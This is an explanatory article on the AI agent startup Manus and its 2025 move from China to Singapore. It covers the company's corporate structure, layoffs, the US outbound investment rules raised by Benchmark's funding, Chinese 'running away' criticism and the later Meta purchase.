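# Manus's 2025 move from China to Singapore and the "running away" debate

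## What is Manus, and what did it move to Singapore in 2025?

Manus is an AI agent, software that uses a language model to plan a multi-step task and carries it out with tools such as a web browser and a code interpreter. Its maker, Butterfly Effect, started in Beijing and Wuhan and released the product in March 2025. By July the company had moved its headquarters and core engineers to Singapore and was laying off most of its remaining staff in China. An American venture capital firm had just led a funding round that the US Treasury was reportedly reviewing. Some Chinese commentators called the move *paolu* (跑路), "running away", a colloquial term often used for a boss who disappears and leaves debts, staff or customers behind. Meta agreed to buy the company that December, and in April 2026 Beijing ordered the parties to undo the purchase. On 1 September 2026 Manus announced that it was operating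 independently again under its founding team.

### The company and its product

Xiao Hong, the chief executive, previously ran Nightingale Technology, a software company in Wuhan that made apps for the messaging platform WeChat. According to The Wire China's *Manus, Meta and a Deal That Goes to the Heart* (2026), he founded Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology in 2022, and its first product was Monica, a browser extension that uses AI to summarise YouTube videos and PDFs. Ji Yichao, now chief scientist, joined in 2023 after investors helped recruit him, according to an interview with Xiao summarised in ChainCatcher's *Manus founder reveals financing information for the first time*. Zhang Tao, the third co-founder of Manus, runs product.

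Manus launched by invitation only in early March 2025. In the demonstration, a user typed a request, such as a list of homes in safe New York neighbourhoods with good schools, and the agent completed the task. Butterfly Effect had not trained a foundation model (a large general-purpose model on which other products run) for Manus. SiliconANGLE's *Chinese startup behind Manus reportedly raises $75M in funding* (2025) describes an orchestration engine that splits each request into smaller steps and assigns each step to the most suitable of several agents. It adds that the underlying language model is reportedly Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some critics in China dismissed Manus as a "shell" around other companies' work.

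Manus sold only overseas because it depended on American foundation models, according to TechNode's *Manus AI reports $90 million annualized revenue* (2025). So months before anyone moved to Singapore, engineers in Beijing and Wuhan were already building a product that people in those cities could not ordinarily use.

### The investors and the legal structure

Most of the early money came from Chinese investors. Xiao put the total from the first two rounds at a little over $10 million. ZhenFund, which had backed his previous company, funded the first round and joined Tencent, Sequoia China (now HSG) and the entrepreneur Wang Huiwen in the second. After the launch, The Information reported in March 2025 that the company was talking to investors, including American venture firms, about a valuation of at least $500 million, roughly five times the previous one. On 25 April Bloomberg reported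 that Benchmark, a Silicon Valley firm, had led a $75 million round at about that valuation.

The company later confirmed the $75 million and the board seat for Benchmark's Chetan Puttagunta, but not the valuation. In a December 2025 update, Manus said the round took place "prior to our launch", which cannot refer to the March release if The Information was right that talks were still going on afterwards.

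The name Butterfly Effect covers several companies, and a good deal of the later argument turns on which of them one has in mind.

| Company | Registered | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Butterfly Effect Holding | Cayman Islands | Parent company |
| Butterfly Effect Pte | Singapore, August 2023 | Wholly owned by the Cayman parent; operates Manus |
| Butterfly Effect (Hong Kong) | Hong Kong | Sits between the Cayman parent and Red Butterfly |
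| Beijing Red Butterfly Technology | Beijing, July 2023 | Wholly owned through Hong Kong; research and development |
| Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology | Beijing, April 2022 | Xiao's original company; develops the Chinese version of Monica |

The Wire China's reporters took the Cayman company's name from corporate records. Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, a legal analysis of the Meta purchase, treats the Cayman layer as reported by the press but not confirmed by public documents. It is also unclear which Beijing company built Manus. Xu (2025), in *Developer of Viral AI Agent Manus Restructures Teams, Cites Efficiency Push*, called Red Butterfly the product's technical backbone, and CTILS's *The Compliance of the Meta-Manus Transaction* identifies it as the company that launched Manus, with a subsidiary in Wuhan. The Wall Street Journal, which Chambers cites, credited engineers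 at Beijing Butterfly Effect with the early version. Xiao became the legal representative of both companies, so the distinction may have mattered little in daily work, but it matters more to a regulator trying to establish who transferred what to whom.

### What "moving headquarters" meant

A company that says it has moved its headquarters may have changed where it is registered, where its managers live and make decisions, where its staff work, or where it does business. Of these, registration changed least for Butterfly Effect. Its Singapore company had existed since August 2023, and the privacy policy had described Manus as that company's product since launch. The Beijing companies stayed on the Chinese register. UTS (2026) describes a Cayman and Singapore structure replacing a Beijing-centred one by mid-2025, with operational control passing to the Singapore company. That fairly describes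 who was in charge, but the Singapore company was almost two years old by then.

There is little evidence for The Wire China's view that the 2023 registration is a sign the founders were already planning to move. The Singapore company used a secretarial firm's address as its registered address until June 2025, and Chinese start-ups that raise dollars commonly set up offshore companies without sending anyone abroad. A later filing is, if anything, evidence against an early plan to move. In May 2025, according to TAIBO's *Manus affiliated company Beijing Red Butterfly Technology increases capital by 100%* (2025), Red Butterfly doubled its registered capital from $10 million to $20 million and made Xiao its legal representative. Registered capital is only the sum that owners undertake to pay in, so the increase does not prove that they meant to expand in Beijing, but it is an odd step for a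 group with a settled plan to empty its Beijing offices within weeks.

What did change was where people worked and where the company did business, and most of that change fell between May and August 2025.

### The move, step by step

The founders moved first, with Xiao, Ji and Zhang going to Singapore in May, according to The Decoder's *The startup behind Manus AI shuts down its entire China team*, which relays reporting by The Information. In June the Singapore company changed its address from the secretarial firm's to a WeWork. Its updated registration documents listed a home address in the city for Xiao and an identification number of the kind issued to long-term visa holders.

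Zhang made the change public on 18 June at SuperAI, a conference in Singapore. "This company right now is headquartered in Singapore," he said (South China Morning Post, quoted in Malay Mail, 2025). He also mentioned offices in Tokyo and California. Advertisements for Manus had begun to appear at Singapore's bus stops and subway stations that month. The company was also recruiting AI engineers and data analysts there, at monthly salaries of US$8,000 to US$18,000, according to Malay Mail.

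Managers told staff in China of the consequences only on Monday 7 July, and spoke of "adjustments to the company's structure", according to a Chinese report translated in TAIBO's *Manus cleared Weibo, official website shows 'unavailable in your area'* (2025). News of the layoffs broke the next day. That evening the company told The Paper, a Shanghai news outlet, that it had adjusted some business teams for efficiency.

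By 11 July, the company's pages on Weibo and Xiaohongshu, two large Chinese social media platforms, were empty. TAIBO's *Insiders say that everything is normal for Manus* (2025), a translation of a piece from the Chinese outlet Huxiu, quotes an unnamed person familiar with the company, who said that the pages had been cleared about a week earlier and that the accounts had only ever carried two official posts. The Asia Business Daily's *'Second DeepSeek' Manus Halts Service Development in China*, relying on a Hong Kong newspaper, says the company deleted its WeChat and Xiaohongshu accounts entirely.

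People in mainland China who opened the Manus website that week saw a notice that the product was "not available in your region". Many took this for a new block. Huxiu's source said that Manus had restricted mainland users since its release and that anyone signing up needed a Google account. The source was clearly sympathetic to the company, but the claim fits with the fact that the product had been sold only abroad from the start. The notice itself was new, and replaced a promise that a Chinese version was under development, which reporters still saw on the homepage on 8 July.

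That Chinese version was the most substantial thing the company gave up in its home market. On 11 March, five days after the launch, Manus had announced a partnership with the team behind Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models. They planned to rebuild all of Manus's functions on Qwen models and Chinese computing platforms, which would have ended the Chinese version's dependence on American suppliers. In July the Weibo post announcing the partnership disappeared with the rest. City News Service's *China's AI agent Manus relocates HQ to Singapore* (2025) reports that a former employee laid off in the restructuring told a Chinese news site the project would not go ahead. Neither company seems to have announced an end to it. Caixin Global's *Chinese AI Startups Look Overseas to Cash In on More Mature Markets* (2025), published on 23 July, reported that there had been no further news.

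### How many people lost their jobs, and on what terms

Nearly everyone repeats the staffing figures from TMTPost's 8 July report, *China's Viral AI Agent Startup Manus Relocates to Singapore*. Butterfly Effect had about 120 employees in China. More than 40 of them, the core technical staff, had transferred to Singapore, and the company was offering the others severance "ranging from N+3 to 2N".

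In Chinese severance terms, N is one month's pay for each year of service. A worker with two years' service would get five months' pay under N+3 (2 + 3) and four under 2N (2 × 2). The two formulas both give six months' pay at three years' service, and 2N is worth more only after that. Beijing Butterfly Effect was founded in April 2022, so hardly anyone could have had much more than three years' service by July 2025, and N+3 would have been the better offer for most staff. Both formulas give more than N, the usual legal minimum for a lawful layoff, and the law requires 2N only for unlawful dismissals. TMTPost described offers, however, so its report doesn't establish who got which package or what anyone finally received.

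Accounts of the scale of the layoffs differ less than their wording suggests. TechNode wrote in July that the company had laid off "part of its workforce" in China. Lin, in *Has China become too risky a home for AI startups?*, cited The Paper in writing that it had dismissed dozens of people and closed most of its Chinese operations. The Decoder's headline said the entire China team had been let go, and a Bloomberg column reprinted as The Star's *Manus AI's 'de-China' playbook is a trap* (2025) refers to the reported elimination of every job in China. If the workforce was 120 and a little over 40 people transferred, somewhat fewer than 80 were left. Those people could be described as "dozens" or as part of the workforce, but they were also the entire team remaining in China after the engineers left.

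Sources mainly disagree about how far the layoffs had got by mid-July. The Decoder's text is milder than its headline, saying that several dozen employees were in China until the week before and that "many" had since left. Huxiu's source said on 14 July that the layoffs were still under way. The former employee quoted by City News Service expected the company to keep no offices or business teams in China, and later evidence supported this forecast. In August the Financial Times reported that the Chinese offices were empty, and by December Manus counted 105 people in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco and listed nobody in China. If all of the forty-odd transferred engineers were among the 105, the other sixty or so were new hires or people who had already been working abroad.

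Two later summaries get the numbers wrong. BISI's *The Manus Case and Cross-border Tech Control* says the team in China shrank from 120 to 40, which implies that the 40 stayed. Chambers, relying on press reports, says most of the Chinese employees relocated to Singapore, but on the 2025 figures only about a third did. The reports from the time deserve more weight, since several describe the 40 as technical staff who moved.

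### What stayed in China

The Internet Governance Project's *Identity Engineering* (2026) describes a clean break in which Manus closed its Beijing and Wuhan offices, dismissed everyone outside the core team and blocked Chinese internet addresses. Its account of the offices and staff agrees with the other evidence, but it leaves out the legal entities and one product.

In January 2026 The Wire China found that Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology still existed, with Xiao as its legal representative and second-largest shareholder. Monica.cn, the Chinese version of the company's first product, was still running, although it is unclear who maintained it after the offices emptied. When Meta announced the purchase, it said Manus would shut its operations in China, which suggests that some remained. A Meta spokesman told The Wire China that the wind-down would include Monica.cn but gave no date.

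In July 2025, Malay Mail reported the new headquarters in Singapore but added, citing the Singaporean daily Lianhe Zaobao, that Butterfly Effect "remains based in China". Both statements could be true, because the Beijing company was still there. The record supports the claims that the founders, the core engineers and the running of Manus moved to Singapore and that nearly all the group's employment in China had ended by August 2025, but not that Butterfly Effect had left China altogether by then.

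## Why did Manus leave China, and how much did American investment rules matter?

The founders went to Singapore in May 2025, the same month news broke of the Treasury's interest in their American funding. American investment rules probably played a part in the company's departure from China, but a less direct one than the timing suggests. Moving after the deal could not change the deal's legal status, and under the rules in force in 2025, a Singapore headquarters alone would not have made Butterfly Effect a non-Chinese company for its next American investor.

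### The Treasury's inquiry and Benchmark's critics

Semafor's *US Treasury examining Benchmark Capital’s ties to Chinese startup Manus AI* (9 May 2025) reported, citing anonymous sources, that the Treasury had asked Benchmark whether its investment in Manus fell under new restrictions on American money going into Chinese AI and, if not, why not. Benchmark had not yet replied to the Treasury. Benchmark and the Treasury declined to comment to Semafor, and Manus did not respond. The law firm Proskauer later described the inquiry in a client note, but relied on press reports.

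Benchmark had not notified the Treasury of the investment, and Semafor reported that the inquiry followed criticism from other investors. Josh Wolfe, co-founder of the venture firm Lux Capital, posted that the deal "makes zero sense". Delian Asparouhov, a partner at Founders Fund, wrote that he was not calling Benchmark's partners Chinese assets, "but they are def assets to China". In July, Bloomberg Law's *Benchmark’s Manus Deal Sparks Backlash Over Chinese AI* (2025) quoted him comparing the investment to funding Russia's space programme in 1972. The same article reports that Republican senators portrayed the deal as effectively helping the Chinese government and suggested that Congress should act. At a Senate hearing on 8 May, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, was asked whether the deal served the national interest. He answered that if America attracted the best people, the money would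 follow.

Benchmark's position is known mostly from second-hand accounts. Several American law firms had advised it that the rules did not cover the investment. According to the blog Interconnected, the deal was commercially typical of Benchmark, which looks for large stakes in young companies. Bill Gurley, one of the firm's best-known partners, had argued in April that American limits on Nvidia's H20 chips would speed up Chinese innovation, but he was commenting on chip policy, not defending this deal.

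### What the American rule covers

The Outbound Investment Security Program carries out an executive order that President Biden signed in August 2023. Its details are in the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024), which took effect on 2 January 2025. The duties fall on American investors, not on the companies they invest in. An investor has to comply when it buys shares in a "covered foreign person", a company that both is tied to China (including Hong Kong and Macau) and engages in a listed activity.

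A company can meet the first half in several ways:

- It is incorporated or headquartered in China, or has its principal place of business there, meaning the main place from which managers direct, control or coordinate its activities.
- Chinese citizens, companies or state bodies together hold at least half of its shares, votes or board power, wherever the company is. Chinese citizens who are also American citizens or permanent residents do not count.

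A foreign parent can also be a covered foreign person if it holds stakes in Chinese companies that do listed work and account for more than half of the parent's revenue, net income, capital spending or operating expenses.

For AI, the listed activity is developing a system that crosses one of these lines:

| Criterion | Investor must notify the Treasury | Investor may not invest |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | More than 10²³ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations, or 10²⁴ if the data are mainly biological sequences |
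| Military, government intelligence or mass surveillance use | System designed to be used for it | System designed exclusively for it, or intended for it by the developer |
| Cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or control of robots | System intended for any of these | No separate ban |

If the company is on certain American blacklists, the ban extends to work that would otherwise need only notice.

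The difference between the two columns matters because an investor who has to give notice may still go ahead with the deal. The investor files a form within 30 days of completing it and may receive only an acknowledgement. Nothing in the reporting suggests that Butterfly Effect was on a blacklist or built Manus for any of the listed uses, so the case depends on computing power and the meaning of "develop".

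### Did Manus develop AI in the rule's sense?

Benchmark's lawyers reportedly argued that Manus was a "wrapper", a product built on other companies' models, and so did not advance Chinese AI. They had a strong argument for the parts of Manus that ran on unmodified models, because of how the rule defines "develop". To develop software of this kind, a company has to do design work on the underlying model or make a "substantive modification" to it, and an orchestration engine that passes tasks to Claude does not change Claude. The rule's definition of an AI system does not help the lawyers, because it includes any software that runs "in whole or in part" on a model.

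Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new examples, is harder for them. Semafor reported that Manus used models from Anthropic, Alibaba and possibly others, and that it fine-tuned some of them. In its commentary on the rule, the U.S. Department of the Treasury treats a change as substantive if it serves to "advance or repurpose the performance, function, or capability" of someone else's product. Fine-tuning a general model to plan an agent's tasks seems to fit. The rule exempts fine-tuning done strictly for a company's own internal, non-commercial use. Pillsbury, another law firm, pointed out that the Treasury had not defined the exact limits of that use, but a product on sale to the public is surely outside them.

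Even then, the rule covers a fine-tuned model only if it was "trained using" more than 10²³ operations, and the text doesn't specify whose training counts. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 6.3 × 10²³ operations, and one with 70 billion parameters about 6.3 × 10²⁴. If the original developer's computing counts, an investor in a Chinese company that fine-tuned either model for sale would have to give notice, but the ban would not apply. If only the fine-tuner's own computing counts, a start-up of Butterfly Effect's size would almost certainly stay far below the threshold.

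Proskauer's summary is that notice would be due if Manus developed its own models, but this omits the threshold of 10²³ operations. A company can train a small model of its own without reaching that threshold, and it might conceivably reach it by modifying someone else's model.

Semafor raised the broader concern that, with more money, Manus might advance AI without training a large model, since much recent progress had come from new ways of running models. Ji Yichao, the chief scientist, had written that the agent showed "emergent capabilities", and in 2024 he had published open models meant to reproduce OpenAI's o1 reasoning model. Semafor's concern is a fair criticism of the rule, whose technical thresholds measure only training, but it does not show that the lawyers misread the rule.

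### Was Butterfly Effect a Chinese company when Benchmark invested?

The lawyers also argued that the company was not technically based in China. A person familiar with the matter told Semafor that the parent was a Cayman company, that its employees worked in the United States, Singapore, Japan and China, and that it stored its data outside China on Western companies' cloud servers.

This argument is much weaker. Cayman registration only means that the parent was not incorporated in China. The definition does not depend on where data is stored or on merely having staff in several countries. The principal place of business depends on where managers ran the company when Benchmark bought its shares. The founders had not yet moved and appear to have been running the business from China, whether the round closed shortly before Bloomberg's April report or, as the company later wrote, before the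 launch. The rule would not have covered a deal completed before 2 January 2025, but a date that early is hard to reconcile with reports of investor talks in March.

The ownership test suggests the same conclusion. At the reported figures, $75 million would have bought 15% of the company if the $500 million valuation included the new money, and 13% if it did not. Most of the rest presumably belonged to the founders and their earlier, mainly Chinese, investors. The exact shareholdings and how the Treasury would classify each investment fund are unclear, but the Chinese total would be below half only if the shares were distributed unusually.

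Red Butterfly, the research subsidiary in Beijing, might also have brought the parent under the rule. If its work counted as developing a listed AI system, and it accounted for more than half of the Cayman parent's operating expenses, the rule would cover the parent wherever its managers were based.

Benchmark's case therefore depended almost entirely on the meaning of "develop". The Internet Governance Project concludes that Manus "apparently" fell under the programme before the investment because it was a China-based company operating in China. This reasoning covers the half of the test about location, but not whether Manus's work counted as development.

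### What could a move after the investment change?

Under the rule, the Treasury judges a share purchase by what the investor knew at the time or could have learned through reasonable inquiry. Nothing Butterfly Effect did between May and July could therefore change how the rule applied to a funding round that Bloomberg had reported in April. The founders' departure did not remove any duty Benchmark had to notify the Treasury. If Benchmark had no such duty because Manus did not develop AI as the rule defines it, the company could have stayed in Beijing as far as this rule was concerned.

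A move could affect the next funding round, since each new purchase of shares must be assessed separately. If the company's managers were in Singapore and it spent little in China, its headquarters and place of business would no longer make it Chinese, and its subsidiary's costs would no longer bring it under the rule. But it would still count as Chinese while Chinese citizens and companies held at least half of it. One commenter asked the U.S. Department of the Treasury to exempt Chinese citizens who no longer live in China. Treasury refused because people could then avoid the rule by moving to a third country.

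Clearing a Weibo page has no bearing on any of the American programme's tests, and moving the founders satisfies only some of them. This makes it hard to accept the Internet Governance Project's view that Manus took every relocation step to conform to the programme. The project's article also mentions Benchmark's "guidance" but gives no evidence of what Benchmark advised or required.

A political link is more plausible. Senators were calling for action, and Semafor reported that the Trump administration was considering tighter limits. Whatever the legal position, an American firm thinking of investing in a later round would have had less to defend in public if the founders and engineers were in Singapore.

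### How the inquiry ended, and what the COINS Act changes

The inquiry was unresolved when Semafor reported on it, and Proskauer still described it as under way around the beginning of June. The Internet Governance Project discussed the investment at length after Meta's purchase but mentioned no finding. It is unclear whether the Treasury accepted the lawyers' arguments, reached some other decision or dropped the matter once the company had moved. The investment seems to have survived, since Manus later confirmed it.

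Congress has since put outbound investment controls into statute with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act, which became law in December 2025 as part of the annual defence bill. Senator John Cornyn, a Texas Republican who had long wanted such measures, called their inclusion "a significant win against the Chinese Communist Party", according to Capitol Releases. The Act does not cover Benchmark's investment because it excludes transactions completed before 18 December 2025. Freshfields' *New outbound investment legislation and FAQs* explains that the older rules stay in force until the Treasury issues new ones, which are due by March 2027.

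For a company like Butterfly Effect, the biggest change is in which companies count as Chinese. Under Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4589 (Definitions)*, a company still counts if it is incorporated in China, has its principal place of business there, or is half owned by Chinese companies, the Chinese state or senior political figures. But Freshfields notes that ownership by ordinary Chinese citizens is no longer enough, and that the statute omits the test based on a Chinese affiliate's share of revenue or costs. If the new rules follow this wording, a start-up mostly owned by its Chinese founders could stop counting as Chinese by moving to Singapore, which it could not do in 2025.

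The Internet Governance Project instead reads the Act as broadening the rules, because it also covers companies under Chinese "direction or control". The Act keeps the 50% ownership threshold, although the Project writes that the new standard replaces fixed ownership thresholds. The direction or control must come from the Chinese state, a Chinese company or a senior political figure, so a founder's Chinese citizenship alone is not enough. The Act could still cover a Singapore company that took instructions from an affiliate in Beijing, but that depends largely on how the Treasury defines control.

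Two smaller changes would also have mattered in this case. The Treasury will have to offer investors confidential, non-binding guidance on whether a planned deal is prohibited. Benchmark could not get such guidance and relied on its law firms. The Act also exempts an American buyer who takes over a Chinese owner's entire interest in a company outside China, so a foreign base is useful to founders who hope to sell to an American company. The Treasury's 2024 proposal had already listed buyouts of Chinese owners among its exceptions.

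### The other explanations

The best evidence of what the company's leaders were thinking comes from Osawa's report for The Information, *Startup Behind Manus AI Agent Navigates U.S.-China Tensions After Benchmark Deal*. Two anonymous sources with knowledge of the discussions said the leaders had talked about setting up a new headquarters outside China. The founders and some investors had also discussed splitting the global and domestic businesses into entirely separate companies, which could have kept a Chinese business going. Osawa inferred from the talk of a new headquarters that the company did not want its Chinese roots to limit its business in the United States.

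According to the Internet Governance Project, Manus explained the move by saying that it had been international from the start and wanted to avoid foreign restrictions and use American models such as Claude. But it was already using such models before the move, which could at most have made that access more secure. Its customers were also already abroad, though a Singapore address might reassure some of them. Lin suggests that the label "Chinese AI company" can complicate partnerships in America and Europe.

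Lin also calls access to advanced chips a major factor, but acknowledges that Manus had not publicly explained its move in detail. That explanation fits a company that trains large models in Chinese data centres better than it fits Manus, which trained no foundation model and ran on Western cloud servers. Chip limits might have been a reason to drop the planned Chinese version, but they hardly explain moving the whole company.

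There is even less evidence that competition in China drove the move. Manus had no mainland customers to lose. Strong Chinese rivals may have made the promised local version less attractive, but this is speculation.

Future fundraising is a better explanation for the move. Lin argues that a Singapore headquarters suited Benchmark and would make the company more attractive to later investors, some of whom have to answer to American backers. This too is inference, though it fits the discussions Osawa reported. A planned sale is a more doubtful explanation, because the evidence from mid-2025 doesn't show that the founders had one in mind, though Meta's purchase in December led some people in Chinese venture capital to see the move as a playbook for selling to American buyers.

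Pressure over American investment is the most likely reason Manus left China when it did, although the case for it rests on the order of events and on anonymous sources. Manus relied on Claude and on foreign customers as much in March as in July. That reliance explains why it could leave without much harm to its existing business, but not the timing. By May, Manus had also gained a prominent American investor, and the investment had caused a public row in the United States.

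## Why did Chinese critics call the move "running away", and does the charge hold?

*Paolu* usually means leaving people unpaid, and there is no sign that Butterfly Effect did that. It offered its Chinese staff severance, and Manus kept running for customers abroad. The critics had a stronger case about how the company left. It told its staff late and did not publicly explain why it dropped the Chinese version it had announced. Some critics also thought the founders owed China something for the engineers and the industry behind Manus, and critics raised that argument again after the sale to Meta.

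### What the word implies, and why it stung

The word *paolu* combines the characters for "run" and "road". Chinese newspapers commonly use it for factory owners who vanish before payday, or gym chains that close overnight with their members' prepaid fees. In the late 2010s they used it for online lenders whose bosses disappeared with savers' money. Chinese also has an approving term for a company that expands abroad, *chuhai* (出海), "going to sea". Critics who chose *paolu* instead implied that Manus's founders had slipped away to avoid debts, if only moral ones.

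It is hard to say who first described Manus's move as "running away". The Internet Governance Project attributes the phrase to "some commentators" without naming them, and the insider Huxiu quoted on 14 July was evidently answering the same charge.

The accusation stung because China's government and state media had welcomed Manus warmly in March. According to the Internet Governance Project, state media and the Wuhan government called it "the next DeepSeek", after the Chinese company whose cheap and capable models had startled the industry that January. According to *Beijing boosts AI startup Manus as China looks for the next DeepSeek*, a Reuters report published in Dawn, the state broadcaster, China Central Television (CCTV), covered Manus for the first time on the same day that Beijing's municipal government announced that the Chinese version of Monica had completed the registration China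 requires of generative AI apps. The public was keen too, and TMTPost reported that people were reselling invitation codes for up to 100,000 yuan, roughly $14,000.

The Chinese press was less united than the comparison with DeepSeek suggests. Lingua Sinica's *China Chatbot 16*, an issue of a newsletter on Chinese media, notes that Beijing Daily found no consensus on Manus among engineers and venture capitalists. The Beijing News reported that only a third of requests were succeeding because of heavy traffic, and on 10 March Science and Technology Daily urged readers to stay calm. Some of the criticism in July therefore continued an earlier argument about whether Manus had deserved the attention. City News Service, for instance, ended its report on the move with the complaint that the product was a "shell".

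### What Chinese outlets reported and what they argued

After social media posts alleged layoffs, The Paper published the company's response on 8 July. The same day, zhangxinyue reported the transfers and severance offers in TMTPost. The article was not hostile. It treated Manus as part of a trend and mentioned HeyGen, an AI video company that had moved from Shenzhen to Los Angeles and asked its Chinese investors to sell their stakes to American ones. It also quoted Shen Meng, an analyst at Xiang Song Capital, who argued that a company whose agent relies on several foreign models is more exposed to restrictions than one that develops its own. He said Singapore offered "neutral ground".

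Blue Whale News reported the details that did the company most harm, the short notice to staff and the end of the Qwen project. On 11 July the outlet San Yan Pro combined these reports with its own commentary. In TAIBO's English version, the writer complained that a product born in China was not available there, even though the company had large investors and plenty of technical partners. The writer added that the Alibaba partnership now looked like wishful thinking on Alibaba's side, because the Qwen team had enthusiastically reposted the March announcement and Manus had since deleted the original. The writer also asked why Manus could not even work with Qwen if restrictions by certain companies were keeping it out of China.

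Other commentary treated Manus as a struggling business. GMT Eight's *Manus Exits China Market Amid $500 Million Valuation* (2025) summarises an analysis by the Chinese outlet Zhidao, which blamed scarce chips, high subscription prices and a fall in monthly active users from 20 million to about 10 million. The user figures cannot be right. Manus was still invitation-only in March, and City News Service reports 23.76 million *visits* to its website that month, so visits were probably mistaken for users. Traffic did fall afterwards, but bosses who abscond are generally escaping a failing business, and Manus was not failing. Huxiu's *Manus的生存悖论* ("Manus's survival paradox", 2026) reports that annualised recurring revenue passed $100 million eight months after the launch.

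### What the company and its founders replied

In its statement of 8 July, Manus gave efficiency as the reason and said it would concentrate on its core business. Efficiency can explain cutting duplicated or unprofitable teams, but it hardly explains cutting nearly all the company's jobs in China while hiring in Singapore, where, as GMT Eight points out, labour is expensive. Manus declined to give TMTPost details of the restructuring or say when the Chinese version would be ready.

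Xiao Hong, the chief executive, wrote on social media on 10 July that annual recurring revenue was the wrong thing to aim for. AI was still in its early days, he argued, and a company could reasonably give up short-term income so that more people could use its product. He added that companies in a global market face many troubles that don't come from the business or its value to users, and he recalled a saying of his college idol about hardship beyond words. He wrote that it would all be worth it if the team proved that a founder born in China could also succeed with global products "in the new environment".

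San Yan Pro presented Xiao's post as being about the relocation. It probably was, but in the text San Yan Pro printed, Xiao does not mention Singapore or the layoffs, or say what the troubles were. They could have been American pressure over the Benchmark investment. San Yan Pro's writer was unimpressed and asked what exactly the unspeakable hardship was. Xiao's post offered nothing to the dismissed staff or to people waiting for a Chinese version. Still, he called himself a Chinese-born founder in the same week that people noticed the company's empty Chinese pages, so he does not seem to have been trying to hide where he came from.

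The unnamed insider in Huxiu's report gave the fullest defence on 14 July. The source said that the company had not fled and that its business was normal, and linked the layoffs to the considerable income Manus had earned overseas since its release, not to fleeing. The source also saw nothing wrong with moving headquarters, because Manus had been an international product from the start and had to comply with data protection laws in California, the European Union, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. In GMT Eight's summary, the source denies that the headquarters moved at all. That seems to be a misreading, since the source defends the relocation in TAIBO's translation.

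Data protection law is a weak explanation for the move. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation applies to any company that offers services to people in the EU, wherever the company is based, and California's privacy law also covers outside companies that do enough business there. Manus therefore had the same duties under these laws in Singapore as in Beijing. A Singapore headquarters might have reassured foreign customers who worried about the Chinese authorities' access to their data, but neither law required one.

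On 19 July, Ji Yichao, the chief scientist, published an essay about engineering. It can look like a further reply to the critics because TechNode reported it in the same item as the exit from China. Ji explained why Manus builds on other companies' models and focuses on "context engineering", the work of deciding what information a model receives at each step of a task. At his earlier company, Peak Labs, he had developed his own models, but GPT-3 and Flan-T5 overtook them. Huxiu's 2026 essay, which calls the piece engineering notes, adds that improvements of this kind can reach users within hours instead of weeks. If Ji was answering any criticism, it was the older "shell" complaint.

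### Did the company abscond?

The evidence on pay supports the company. Manus offered severance above the usual legal minimum, and none of the July reports mentions unpaid wages or suppliers. But it treated its staff poorly in how it informed them. Most employees in China learned what would happen to them nearly three weeks after co-founder Zhang Tao had publicly announced the new headquarters.

China's Labour Contract Law requires an employer that is laying off 20 or more people for economic reasons to explain the situation to the union or the whole staff 30 days in advance. Employers often avoid this procedure by negotiating departures one by one and offering more than the minimum severance pay. The talks and offers reported that week look like this method, which is lawful if the employees agree. Discussing severance with staff is also inconsistent with "running away" in the sense of a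 boss absconding.

Mainland users lost less than the "not available in your region" notice suggested. If the insider was right that Manus had restricted them since its release, the move took no service away from them. They did lose the company's promise of a future release. In March it had written that it hoped to bring Manus to Chinese users "as soon as possible", without giving a date.

Manus faced real obstacles to a Chinese launch. GMT Eight's *Manus's Singapore Shift* says its reliance on American models clashed with China's rules for generative AI and complicated registration. But rebuilding Manus on Qwen was supposed to remove that obstacle, so San Yan Pro's question was a good one. None of the July replies explains why the founders gave up either that project or the separate Chinese company they had discussed with investors.

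The insider also played down the deleted posts, saying that they involved no change of strategy. But if there had only ever been two official posts, as the insider said, one was presumably the announcement of the Qwen partnership, the post that mattered to Chinese users. It is also hard to believe that a company could give up its Chinese version without changing its strategy. The deletions did not hide where the company had gone, though, since Manus's overseas accounts carried on as usual and its new headquarters was already public knowledge.

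So the company did not abscond, but it broke a public commitment and avoided saying so. If it had announced in June that the Chinese version was cancelled, critics would still have complained about the move but would have had less reason to call it running away.

### What did the founders owe China?

The accusation that Manus took what China offered and then left is harder to test, because it depends on what counts as support. The Internet Governance Project, describing how the Chinese government would see the sale to Meta, mentions the domestic talent pool, policy encouragement and the advantages of Chinese industry. Manus plainly benefited from some of these. Engineers in Beijing and Wuhan worked on it, and Xiao had learned his trade making tools for WeChat. According to Huxiu's essay, Tencent and the Chinese software company Minglue invested several hundred million yuan in his previous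 business, Nightingale, before Minglue bought it.

There is much less evidence of direct help from the state. The Wire China reports that Manus turned down meeting requests and investment offers from Chinese authorities, and that in May 2025 Xiao quickly denied a rumour that the Wuhan government might invest. Xiao also struggled at first to raise private money. Liu Yuan, a partner at ZhenFund, has said that almost every venture capital firm in China rejected Xiao, although Liu set up more than 130 chat groups to introduce him to investors. Liu backed Xiao early and has an obvious interest in telling the story this way, but the sums involved support his account. Huxiu's essay says that Xiao's team raised no more than 8 million yuan in the years when it was working on its WeChat publishing tool.

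Refusing official money helps the founders' case, since it suggests that they did not take public funds and then leave. But founders who were already thinking of leaving would also have reason to refuse the money, to avoid the obligation that came with it. The Internet Governance Project lists turning down state-owned funds among the steps a company would have to take to stop counting as Chinese.

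If having developed among Chinese engineers and customers creates a duty to stay, almost every successful Chinese start-up has that duty, and none could properly move its headquarters abroad. Few people would defend so broad a rule, and even the state-affiliated commentators who later condemned the sale to Meta did not. It is easier to defend a narrower duty for founders to keep the particular promises they make and treat their staff decently. By that standard, Manus's worst failing was over the Chinese version. Beijing was showing signs in March of supporting a rollout inside China, and officials may well have felt misled when the company left instead. This complicates the judgement a little, although CCTV coverage and a completed registration did not amount to a contract.

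### How the sale to Meta divided opinion again

After Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, the move looked like the first step in a plan, whether or not it had been one. According to the Internet Governance Project, people in Chinese venture capital and technology were excited by what they saw as a new strategy of giving up a company's Chinese identity, raising American capital and selling to an American buyer. Others saw founders leaving with what Chinese talent and policy had helped them build.

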